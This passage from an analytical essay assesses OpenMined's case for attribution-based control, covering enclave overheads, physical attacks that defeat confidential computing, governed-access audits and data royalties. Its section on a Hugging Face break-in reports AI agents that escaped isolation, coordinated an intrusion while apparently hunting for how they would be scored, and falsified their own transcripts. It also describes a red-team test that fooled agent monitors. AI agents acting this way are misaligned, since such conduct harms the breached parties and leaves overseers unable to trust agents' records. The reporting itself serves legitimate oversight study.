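| Asad and Grunseid | Inference on four to eight B200s, 229 billion weights, tuned software | 1.5–3% |
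| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s, about 40 billion weights | 10–13% |

Users would notice the added delay more than the lost throughput. The two models Wang and colleagues tested took 22 and 28 per cent longer to produce the first token of an answer. The larger model also reached its maximum load at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. Wang and colleagues advise operators of similar systems to reserve 15 to 25 per cent more capacity.

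Only the result of 1.5 to 3 per cent resembles HTTPS, and it comes from the newest hardware and the largest model in the table. NVIDIA's own benchmarks are similar, showing up to 98 per cent of normal speed. NVIDIA and the researchers Asad and Grunseid all have an interest in a low number, because NVIDIA makes the chips and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a vendor in this market. But Asad and Grunseid changed only the confidential setting between paired runs on the same machine, and they published the bad results along with the good ones.

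How well confidential mode works for training is less certain. Developers train leading models on many thousands of GPUs across many machines, but Asad and Grunseid used a single machine with eight GPUs. They did not measure traffic between machines, which they expect to be harder to handle in confidential mode. This gap matters less for a design like FlexOlmo, because a hospital might well train an expert the size of Jiang and colleagues' 1-billion-weight model on one machine.

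The HTTPS comparison doesn't hold when a whole language model runs under encryption. *Cachemir* (2026) describes a system that does this with homomorphic encryption. Each ciphertext (block of encrypted data) holds 32,768 numbers and, at the stated settings, can take up about 29 megabytes. The same numbers would take up 66 kilobytes unencrypted, in the 16-bit format common for language models, so encryption can make the data about 440 times larger. Each multiplication also reduces how many more the ciphertext can undergo. After 13 in a row, the server has to refresh the ciphertext, which itself requires a chain of 15 multiplications. Much of the work therefore goes into keeping the encryption usable.

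Multi-party computation has also been slow. In 2023, PUMA needed around five minutes to produce one token with a Llama model of 7 billion weights. Wang and colleagues' confidential GPU produced about 25 tokens a second for each request with a model of that size, roughly 7,500 times faster. The gap is probably smaller today, because PUMA ran on ordinary processors and later systems are faster. But enclaves already run models with hundreds of billions of weights, while the 2026 work on homomorphic encryption uses the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.

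Trask and Strahm have a partial defence, because they don't propose running the whole model this way. They would use enclaves for the heavy calculation, homomorphic encryption to combine separately trained pieces of a model, and multi-party computation to combine the pieces' outputs. Adding encrypted numbers takes far less computation than running a model on them. Combining the pieces' outputs avoids the addition problem, but adding their weights together would bring it back. Encryption would hide each hospital's contribution, but the contribution would still be permanent.

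For now, the practical way to satisfy premise 3 is to use an enclave with some light cryptography around it, so the premise depends on how far owners can rely on the enclave.

### What happens when someone can touch the machine

Enclave makers design their products to withstand an attacker who controls all the other software on the server, even if that attacker is an administrator at the cloud company. They don't promise the same protection against someone who can physically tamper with the server, and since 2025 several research teams have shown that such a person can defeat commercial enclaves.

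In 2025, two teams published attacks on Intel enclaves in an older generation of servers. Intel said the attacks were outside the protection it had offered and declined to enter them in the public register of security flaws, but it recommended a feature of its newer chips as additional protection against one of them. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue extended the work to current server chips from Intel and AMD. SC Media, a security news site, reported that the new attack could also undermine NVIDIA's protection for GPUs. Intel maintained its position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said it planned no mitigations. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

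Another team, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, announced a further attack in September 2026. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, an attacker who already controls the server's software needs only brief physical access to carry it out. The attack gave the researchers full control of protected systems on Intel's chips but had a more limited effect on AMD's. A simple software patch won't fix it. Both manufacturers acknowledged the finding and again said that physical attacks were outside their threat models, the range of attacks they design against.

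Manufacturers do repair other kinds of flaw. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists updates for a weakness that an administrator could exploit through software alone. AMD has also made an exception for one attack that requires physical access. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers updates for it as an extra layer of defence.

Some of the attacks let researchers forge an attestation, which is worse than a leak from one machine. The hospital in the example never sees the server and relies entirely on the signed hash. If someone can forge the signature, the hospital will encrypt its records and send them to a machine that offers no protection.

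*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's technology, argues that these results confirm that manufacturers were right to exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. This is a fair defence of the manufacturers, who said from the start what they would not protect against, but it doesn't rescue premise 3 in its full form. The premise says that owners need not trust whoever operates the system, and the operator is usually the party with access to the machine. The guide acknowledges that users have to trust the physical host while distrusting the operator of the software, even though both are typically the same cloud company.

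The hospital has to worry about its records if the developer hosts the machine, and the developer has to worry about its model weights if the hospital does. A neutral host is the obvious compromise, but attestation alone can't show that the machine is with one. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that existing reports certify that a chip is genuine but don't show where it is. It proposes adding evidence of the location, while *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse machines. Intel says that platform owners can show which machines they control. These measures are sensible, but they work by giving the hospital a reason to trust some organisation's locks, guards and reputation.

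The severity of the problem depends on the attacker. A large cloud company that tampered with customers' servers would risk its whole business for one hospital's records. A government that wanted a rival's model weights might consider the risk worthwhile. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty technical mechanisms for governing AI systems in use and found that fifteen have a commercial basis in production today. But he judged these ready only if the company deploying the system cooperates, and rated none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state.

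### Whom owners still have to trust

Large services run on enclaves despite these weaknesses. Trask told Lambert that Apple uses this class of hardware, and Meta uses it for Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* quotes an Ars Technica report that virtually every cloud service relies on it, as do finance and defence contractors. This is good evidence that enclaves work at scale, but weaker evidence that OpenMined's network would work. Apple and Meta each run their own service to protect their users' data, and don't have to let thousands of data owners set different rules for the same model.

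Every user of an enclave has to trust the chip maker. According to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026), Intel relies on a central attestation service while AMD's chips produce their reports locally, but in both cases the checks lead back to the manufacturer's own certificate. Anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing keys, with or without its consent, could make any machine look genuine.

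The connection to the enclave must also be secure. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports research from July 2026 in which a user could check a legitimate server and still send data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the check to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's Private Processing was among the systems affected.

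The hospital's control also depends on the people who review the program. A matching hash shows that the enclave is running the program the hospital approved, but not that the hospital was right to approve it. If the program copies a patient's name into the developer's results, the enclave will encrypt the name and deliver it to the developer. Some mistakes are subtler. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) discusses research claiming that a malicious host can infer sensitive data from how a protected program uses shared parts of the machine. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its guidance, so the hospital depends on them to do so carefully.

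Few hospitals can review the software that runs a large language model. Asad and Grunseid cut the overhead on a single GPU from over 35 per cent to under 1 per cent partly by patching that software. Each patch changes the program's hash and requires another review before the owners release their keys to the new version. Most owners would probably rely on a shared reviewer, whose mistakes would affect all of them.

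Somebody also has to decide which outputs may leave the enclave. In the example with three hospitals, a person can see that a total might expose one hospital's count. No one can inspect millions of answers a day, so owners would have to write rules for the program to apply. A ban on patients' names is easy to enforce, but a ban on answers that help an insurer set prices is much harder, because the same risk score can help a doctor or an insurer, and the enclave has no information about how the recipient will use it after decryption.

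## Does control over data amount to oversight of AI?

Premise 4 of OpenMined's argument is that owners' control over data also provides oversight of AI. An enclave enforces whatever rules its users have approved, and a rule that suits a data owner may do nothing for anyone else. How far the premise holds depends on what an overseer needs to know or limit, which could be the data that went into a model, what the model can do, what it does in use, or what the developer does inside the company.

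### Four things to oversee

Suppose a health regulator has doubts about a chatbot that gives medical advice. The table lists one question of each kind that the regulator might ask. Governed access can help with all of them, but much more with some than with others.

| What the regulator examines | Question | Does governed access help? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Did the developer train on stolen patient files? | Yes, and it is close to necessary if outsiders may not read the data |
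| The model's abilities | Could the chatbot help someone make a dangerous pathogen? | Yes, but it is necessary only if neither side will show the other its secrets |
| Behaviour in use | How often does it tell people with chest pain to stay at home? | Yes, a great deal, because the logs hold users' private conversations |
| The developer's conduct | Did managers ignore a warning from their own staff? | A little, where written records can answer the question |

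Attribution-based control (ABC) is narrower than governed access. It determines whose data supports a prediction, which is directly relevant to the stolen files. A record of the sources behind each answer would also help the regulator trace any bad advice it found. But ABC would not reveal how common the bad advice was or what the managers knew.

### Questions put to private records

OpenMined has tried its tools on the first kind of question with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. EleutherAI hosted a language model's non-public training dataset, and outsiders queried it through OpenMined's PySyft library. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* explains that the partners cared more about demonstrating the method than about what the chosen evaluation found. EleutherAI was also a willing host, whereas a company facing copyright claims over its training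 data would have more to lose from an honest answer.

The best-documented audits using these tools are of systems already in use. In 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. Governments and online platforms then formed the Christchurch Call, which aims to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. In 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter agreed to support OpenMined in building tools that would let outsiders study how platforms' algorithms recommend content.

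*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a pilot at Dailymotion, a French video platform. Dailymotion loaded a table onto a secure server. The table listed each video's title, its tags and how strongly Dailymotion's algorithm recommended it. Outside researchers developed their code on mock data that Dailymotion gave them. They proposed to test whether the algorithm disproportionately amplified highly suggestive videos. Dailymotion reviewed their code and let it run, and the researchers found that the algorithm did not. Because the researchers never saw the underlying data, the two sides avoided a lengthy legal review.

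OpenMined's case study for the British government, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, adds that four outside researchers sent queries to Dailymotion and LinkedIn. The first researcher collected descriptive statistics from both platforms for the others to build on. Differential privacy protected individual users in the results. Beers and Toner also mention a similar collaboration with Twitter. However, the case study lists only those two platforms as deployments and names Twitter as a sponsor, so outside researchers probably did not query Twitter's data in these pilots.

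The pilots succeeded in letting outsiders learn something about a private system while keeping users' records private. But the only finding Beers and Toner report concerns suggestive videos, which the Christchurch Call was not set up to fight. The researchers could also analyse only the data Dailymotion chose to load. A less honest platform could leave out embarrassing records, and Beers and Toner list checks against deleted logs and swapped models among the features still to come. In the terms of structured transparency, the pilots had input and output privacy but little input verification.

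Each platform also set its own privacy budget. A small budget protects users but limits how much anyone can learn about the platform.

### Tests in which both sides keep their secrets

An evaluator usually tests a model's capabilities by sending it questions through the developer's servers. The developer could then record the questions and train later models on them, which would make high scores meaningless. Some questions are also dangerous to share, such as those that test knowledge of biological weapons. If the evaluator runs the model on their own machines instead, the developer has to hand over the weights.

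In a 2024 trial, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute rehearsed a way to avoid both risks. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's private models and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's secret ones. A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the questions, Anthropic and the institute approved the code, and it ran in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which the computation itself took only 1 minute and 11 seconds.

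The procedure would have hidden a secret model's weights and a secret set of questions, but the outside researcher could see the model's full architecture (the way its parts fit together), and Anthropic could read the institute's code. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also warn that in a large cluster of enclaves, the timing of messages between processors might leak information about the model, a problem they say researchers must still solve. Beers and Toner, however, write that the foundational research problems are solved and that larger models require only engineering.

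Tests with real secrets followed in August 2026. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two evaluations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own prompts. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, the announcement by Google DeepMind researchers Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), explains the procedure but does not give the model's scores.

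This is much stronger evidence than the 2024 trial, because each side had something real to lose. But "frontier-class" is a generous description of Flash-Lite, a small 2025 model that Google designed to be cheap. The enclaves also ran on Google's own cloud, so Google's weights stayed on its machines and the evaluators had to trust that nobody at Google would tamper with the hardware.

Evaluators can learn a lot about a model's abilities without double-blind tests. METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, two months before Google announced the first double-blind test of a proprietary model. Isaac and colleagues themselves say that contracts and promises not to log prompts have long kept outside tests confidential. An enclave replaces some of those promises with protections that the evaluator can check. This matters most for tests of cyberattack skills and for governments'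 secret questions, where a leak could do serious harm.

Enclaves also don't supply the computing power that more demanding tests require. To estimate how dangerous its open model gpt-oss could become in the hands of malicious users, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as harmful as possible. Because the work was expensive, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work. To repeat it, an assessor would need a large amount of computing power as well as access to the weights.

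### Would ABC have contained the agents?

The break-in at Hugging Face is a hard case for OpenMined's claim that many AI risks come down to a lack of ABC. The AI agents that broke in were being tested on their ability to exploit security flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that around 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how a program would score them.

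Knowing where the training data came from would not have prevented this break-in. OpenAI could have switched off every source on computer security, but it had good reason to leave them on because it was trying to measure the agents' security skills. Hugging Face owned the data the agents were after and had never agreed to its use. But an owner's rules only restrict those who go through the system that enforces them, and the agents got in using exposed credentials and software flaws.

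The other half of ABC lets users choose the sources for each prediction. A defender of ABC could argue that if OpenAI had limited its agents to a list of approved sources, they could not have acted on each other's messages, and the attack might never have grown. But enforcing the list would have required isolating the agents from each other, which OpenAI had already intended to do and had failed to achieve.

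ABC might be more useful for explaining such behaviour afterwards. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, it also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. With a separable model, investigators could switch off one part and rerun the agents, which would take far less compute than retraining.

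But METR also asks whether particular reinforcement learning runs produced the misbehaviour. Dividing a model by data source would not show this, because no data owner supplied what the model learned in those runs. The developer would have to keep the effects of each run separate or at least save copies of the model between runs, and saving copies does not require ABC.

### What the investigators needed

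Private records, however, were essential, because Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its own systems but only OpenAI had the records that could show why they did it. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the three investigators about 1.2 million entries from the storage system the agents had turned into a message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

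This was governed access in a broad sense, but OpenAI enforced the terms through a building and an agreement rather than an enclave. The investigators could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. Their published report states that, apart from the redactions it mentions, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

PySyft's usual procedure would have suited this work badly, because it works best when the outsider can state the question in advance, and these investigators found out what to ask by reading. They had planned a two-day visit, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then invited them back twice and eventually provided nearly 1,200 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, including some from the first set. The investigators substantially revised their account after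 each return visit.

At 28 minutes per query, as in the 2024 trial, six ten-hour days would have allowed about 130 queries. In practice, the investigators used AI models to read the transcripts, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing. OpenAI could have approved one general-purpose analysis program and run it in an enclave, but a program that lets people read whatever looks interesting keeps little secret from them.

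The quality of the records mattered as much as access to them. Some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, and many transcripts had small gaps. An enclave would have protected these records but not repaired them. The remedy is to keep logs that the agents cannot access, and METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat their tools for observing agents as critical to security. Such logs are governance infrastructure, but they have little to do with data owners.

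OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. The agreed scope left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the damage had spread, and the agents' use of similar message boards during training, which had started in May. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a newspaper report that OpenAI had dictated the terms. He added that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts, apparently by OpenAI's agents, on an abandoned German website, and asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested.

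METR describes the arrangement more favourably. Six of the seven questions closely resembled ones METR had proposed before the investigation, and OpenAI supplied more data several times. Still, the main gaps came from the agreed scope and from OpenAI's decision to shut down the principal model, which OpenAI says its own researchers could not use either. Making the model separable by source would not have closed either gap. The investigation is therefore evidence against the idea that a lack of ABC is the main reason outside evaluations fall short.

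However, governed access could have helped the victim, Hugging Face. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reports that the company asked for the agents' records and that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to release them. Those records mention other companies' services, which is a fair reason not to hand over the whole set. Hugging Face could have submitted a program that searched the records for mentions of its own systems and returned only the matching passages. A hospital would want a similar arrangement when a researcher asks to use its files.

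### Who may ask, and who may refuse

Many people who want more oversight think the main obstacle is legal. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, wrote that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the breach did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in specialists such as METR. Blumenthal wants mandatory independent audits. On this view, better software makes it easier for a company to agree to outside scrutiny but doesn't help if the company refuses.

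PySyft's record supports them on one point. Beers and Toner, who are otherwise enthusiastic about the software, note that in every deployment so far the data owner could approve or reject each question. A hospital needs that veto to protect its patients, but a company under investigation could use it to refuse the questions it fears most. The veto that attracts data owners can therefore make PySyft a weak means of oversight, unless someone else can override a refusal.

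At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, many speakers from universities, industry, civil society and government agreed that outside evaluators need stronger legal as well as technical protection. Beers and Toner mention that a company may suspend a researcher's account or take legal action. Encryption doesn't prevent a company from doing either.

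OpenMined's side replies that refusals usually come with reasons, and that the tools remove some of those reasons. The British case study says that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI. That is a lot to conclude from two platforms and four researchers, especially as the same document warns that PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. Beers and Toner claim more cautiously that companies can no longer use these concerns as "conclusive excuses". They work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined thanks for early funding and support, so they are not entirely independent judges of the software.

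Their version of the reply is convincing for a count taken from a platform's logs, which Dailymotion showed can be done. But the developer of a leading model spread over thousands of processors can still reasonably say that nobody has demonstrated adequate protection. Some refusals also have little to do with secrecy. A company that expects an embarrassing result gains nothing from a tool that reveals that result, even if it hides everything else. Anthropic took part in the 2024 trial but declined a British institute's test of its latest model in 2026.

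The legal and technical positions are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. A court or regulator will find it easier to order access when the order doesn't expose users' conversations or a company's weights. Beers and Toner accept this division of labour and suggest that policymakers can now concentrate on giving researchers legal backing, including for projects that a company would rather decline. OpenMined sees the opposite problem in Europe, where platform law already gives some researchers a right to data but the mechanism for providing it is missing (*DSA Article 40 after EDMO: Europe Has the Right — Now It Needs the Mechanism*).

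### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These embedded evaluators receive the kind of access an employee has, and do not need PySyft or an enclave for it. The access was possible because the companies were willing to trust particular people, under contracts that govern what those people may publish.

Earlier work of this kind shows how such access can be useful. METR's June 2026 progress report describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Posing as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have detected the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would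 find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. In October 2026 it published a similar three-week test at OpenAI, which found several new weaknesses.

The researcher probably could not have done this through approved queries, because it required trying something, watching how the company's systems reacted and then trying something else. Much of what an overseer wants to know about a developer's conduct also takes this kind of trial and error to discover, or is known only to the developer's staff. An embedded evaluator can notice that a team has stopped reading its alerts, but searching the alerts with a program would show only what was in them.

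Embedding outsiders also has drawbacks. The few who get in may see far more than they need, a complaint OpenMined makes about audits in general. They then become targets for attackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Suitable people are also scarce. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* observes that the strongest independent work comes from a few small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

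A developer could combine the two approaches. Someone working inside the company might discover which log contains evidence of a problem, and a dozen outside groups could then query that log through PySyft without having to work there themselves. Nobody appears to have tried this yet.

Oversight uses the same tools as data access when the task is to compute an agreed answer from something its owner won't hand over. PySyft's procedure worked on Dailymotion's logs and EleutherAI's training data and, with an enclave added, on one of Google's models. A hospital could use the same procedure for its patients' records. Neither these tests nor the 2024 trial involved ABC, so they don't support premise 4 in the form OpenMined needs. Containing agents, keeping accurate logs and compelling a reluctant company to answer are separate jobs, and a developer or government that paid only for data access would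 still have to pay for them.

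## Would data owners, labs and governments pay for it?

Premise 5 of OpenMined's argument is that data owners and AI labs would take part in attribution-based control (ABC). Trask and Strahm expect owners to join for the royalties and labs for the data, and they want the US government to pay for the first working system.

### Why owners keep data to themselves

Trask and Strahm blame the copy problem for a failed market in data. Every buyer can resell its copy, so each sale pushes the price down. The buyer can also put the data to many uses that the price didn't cover. They argue this is why Meta, Apple and Google rarely sell the data they collect and instead use it to sell advertising. *Verifiable Computation with Trusted Execution Environments and On-Chain Digital Rights Tokens* (2026) describes much the same problem and proposes that owners instead pool their data and sell the right to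 run a program on the pool.

But some markets in copies of data do work. Newspapers license their archives to AI labs, under contracts that can forbid resale. A lab is a fairly safe buyer because it is large, well known and worth suing if it resells the data. Even if nobody needed a copy, owners would still have other reasons to refuse.

Privacy law is the most obvious obstacle to sharing data. *OpenSAFELY* (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024), a paper about an English platform for research on health records, cites a review of medical and health research in which 8 per cent of papers claimed to make their data public and only 2 per cent did. Nab and colleagues attribute this largely to privacy. Yet less than 0.5 per cent of the papers shared their analysis code, which normally contains no patient data. Some of that code sits in secure systems that are slow to release anything, but Nab and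 colleagues also mention the time and skill that sharing takes, worries about intellectual property, and the lack of credit, none of which would change with better control over data.

Liability is a separate worry. Ali (2026), in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, explains that each general practice in Britain controls its patients' records, and the partners who run the practice are legally accountable for what they share. An enclave makes a leak less likely, but the partners would still be liable for one.

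Poor data quality also holds owners back, since doctors write records to treat patients and the records need preparation for any other use. Nab and colleagues say this can take thousands of lines of code. They describe an attempt to repeat an earlier study. Its patient count differed from the original by 26 per cent, partly because the original study had not listed the codes it used for one lung disease. A network that queried ten hospitals live would face the same problem at each hospital.

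Commercial rivalry could also keep data owners from taking part. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) recounts how Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, which had used its legal material to build a competing product, and how a US court rejected Ross's fair use defence in 2025. With ABC, Thomson Reuters could have refused to support any of Ross's predictions, and Ross would still have had no data. Google, Trask and Strahm's own example, has a similar reason to refuse. It keeps its users' data to itself because the data gives it an advantage, and it would lose some of that advantage by helping a rival's model, however well it controlled the terms.

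Loss of control is therefore one of several reasons. It probably matters most to owners that want their data to do some good and have no product of their own to protect, as is true of many hospitals.

### What a royalty would be worth

Trask and Strahm have in mind a musician's royalty, which pays for the play of a single song, but a prediction may rely on many sources. In a hypothetical example, an AI service earns 1 cent per answer and splits a fifth of that equally among the sources behind the answer.

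| Sources behind each answer | Payment to each source per answer | Answers needed to earn $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 cents | 5 million |
| 10 | 0.02 cents | 50 million |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 cents | 5 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000002 cents | 5 trillion |

A service that receives 2.5 billion prompts a day, as ChatGPT does, would need two days to pay a thousand sources $10,000 each, and more than five years to pay a million sources that much each.

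Retrieval might draw on only five of the million sources for any one answer, so each source selected would earn more for that answer. But each source would also contribute to fewer answers, so average earnings would stay the same. The service would pay owners $5 million a day, or about $1.8 billion a year. Split among a million owners, that is an average of $1,800 a year each, which might not cover the legal fees for reviewing the contract. With only a thousand owners, the average would be $1.8 million, so the scheme suits a few large owners much better than many small ones.

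A specialist service could charge more. If doctors paid $5 for a prediction about a rare disease, and the ten hospitals whose cases made it possible split a fifth of that equally, each would earn 10 cents per prediction, or $1,000 a year from ten thousand predictions. The hospitals might well take part anyway, but for the predictions rather than the royalty.

### How labs get restricted data now

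Labs can also buy a licence to use data that is not freely available. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay the New York Times between $20 million and $25 million a year to use its articles in AI products. To earn $20 million under the invented royalty, the Times would have to be the only source behind 10 billion answers a year. In Britain, organisations that represent authors and publishers are developing a collective licence, under which developers would pay to train AI on the members' work.

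A lab may also take the material first and settle later. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a US court held in 2025 that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that acquiring pirated copies and keeping them in a central library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books. Under the court's reasoning, a lab can avoid such claims by buying one copy of each book, which costs far less than paying a royalty on every answer. Kochetkov calls the law unsettled because courts have applied the same four fair use tests and reached different results.

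Labs pay experts for skills that nobody has written down. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and grade examples for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying these specialists more than $1.5 million a day. Hiring experts lets a lab order exactly the data it wants, including worked problems for reinforcement learning, which a hospital's archive may not contain in usable form.

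Labs get private data most cheaply from their customers, who connect their own files and pay the lab to use them. In *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI*, Riley (2026) argues that an AI agent's value now depends less on the choice of model than on whether the agent can reach a user's email and finances. Riley runs the Data Transfer Initiative, which promotes people's ability to move their data between services, so this conclusion suits his organisation. Still, the tests on Finnish hospital records point to the same conclusion.

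All these arrangements have advantages for a lab over ABC. A licence has a fixed price, whereas royalties under ABC would rise with every answer. A model also retains what it learned from licensed text, but an owner using ABC could withdraw their data while the lab was still under contract to its customers. A lab can use a licence to shut out competitors, which would be hard on a shared network. ABC would also create a record of the sources behind each answer, which anyone suing the lab could use as evidence.

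Trask and Strahm reply that labs will adopt ABC to get new data, because their usual ways of acquiring it are running out. They add that labs could keep their present computing clusters and training methods, and add ABC as a layer that connects them to outside data. This would be persuasive for data that none of the other routes can reach. The best candidates are outcomes that are numerous enough only across many institutions, and the rare disease example suggests that such data may not earn a lab much.

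### An ARPANET for private data

Trask and Strahm expect private companies to underinvest in the network, and compare them to IBM and Bell Telephone, which had little reason to link the nation's computers under a common standard. They want three American agencies to repeat what the government did for the internet. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would set up a small team to assemble the existing parts into a working system with ABC and test it. The National Science Foundation (NSF) would subsidise the first users if they deployed it across their whole institution. NIST, the national standards agency, would write technical standards and promote them abroad.

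As of October 2026, no government appears to have started a programme of this kind, though several American agencies support related work. In March 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed a research agreement with OpenMined. The agreement covers evaluations in which the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). NSF has put more than $10 million into privacy-enhancing technologies. OpenMined is also a partner in the National AI Research Resource, an NSF-led programme that Trask and Strahm suggested as a channel for the subsidies. OpenMined's *Two Years In* reports one approved long-term project there, with Indiana University, to build a tool that removes identifying details from medical text inside an enclave. Most of the proposals OpenMined receives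 through the programme concern health data.

Beers and Toner report that, outside the programme, OpenMined helps the statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy analyse their data jointly without exposing it.

DARPA, NSF and CAISI partnered in 2026, but for a different purpose. Their project, AI Forge, will link AI companies, universities and the intelligence community, according to NSF. Granted AI's blog for grant applicants quotes an announcement that lists the project's subjects as interpretability, control and robustness against attack. DARPA also has a decentralised AI programme, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, but it is about coordinating AI agents on long missions and doesn't involve data owners.

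One American government agency supports confidential evaluation, and another supports access to research data. Both efforts use OpenMined's software, but neither agency has needed ABC.

### OpenSAFELY and who paid for it

Governments pay for governed access when they want the results badly enough. Researchers at Oxford and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine built OpenSAFELY during the COVID-19 pandemic. It lets researchers analyse general practice records for over 99 per cent of people in England. Much like PySyft, it runs their programs inside the data centres of the two companies that hold the records, TPP and Optum (whose system is called EMIS). Researchers see only summary results, which someone checks by hand before release.

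The research has been valuable. The University of Oxford says the platform's analysis of 17 million records shaped national policy on shielding, the advice to vulnerable people to stay at home. *Changes in medication safety indicators in England throughout the covid-19 pandemic* covered 57 million patients by running the same program separately at the two companies and combining the summaries. By the end of 2025, NHS England, which runs the health service, had approved 200 COVID-19 projects, which had led to over 90 papers, according to *NHS OpenSAFELY* (2025).

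Researchers can do a great deal without this design. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, an older government service, provides them with anonymised patient data, and MHRA's *Global impact of UK health data resource highlighted in newly published paper* counts 3,779 papers that used it between 1988 and 2024. The Datalink has run for three decades longer and is not restricted to a single disease, so the totals do not show which design is better.

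OpenSAFELY has relied on donated work, charity and government funding rather than a market. *Ethnic differences in SARS-CoV-2 infection and COVID-19-related hospitalisation* says that the platform started without any funding. TPP did its share of the work for free. The EMIS half went offline pending funding from NHS England or another funder, according to the Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group that runs the platform. In 2025 the Wellcome Trust, a charitable foundation, gave £17 million, of which £10 million was for infrastructure. Minutes that OpenSAFELY (2026) published show that NHS England's contract for the service was due to expire in November 2026 and that officials were hurrying to renew it.

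NHS England now charges £25,000 per project, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026). If all 200 COVID-19 projects had paid this fee, the total would have been £5 million, less than a third of Wellcome's gift. User fees can help cover the running costs of a system like this, but they would have been a poor way to fund building it.

Practices did not join for royalties either. Since July 2025 the government has required them to let approved researchers use coded data from their records to study other diseases. By January 2026 over 80 per cent had agreed to switch the service on. The software was already running when ministers announced the expansion in November 2023, but researchers could not apply until more than two years later. The delay came mostly from permissions, contracts and funding, which better privacy technology would not have provided.

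OpenSAFELY also provides unusually good oversight of the researchers who use it. The platform publishes a log of the code they run on the real data, so a patient or a rival scientist can check what the researchers asked. NHS England decides which projects go ahead after two advisory groups, one of general practitioners and one on data, have reviewed them. The platform's own oversight group includes people from the British Medical Association and from medConfidential, which campaigns for patient privacy. Access and oversight are joint products here, because the software that runs the research also produces the log that reassures doctors and that an auditor would want.

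However, the log covers the conduct of researchers, and the platform would be of limited use to an AI developer. The platform leaves out the free text of doctors' notes, which the New York researchers used to train their hospital models. The people who check results can read a table of averages but could not tell whether a patient's history was hidden in a billion model weights.

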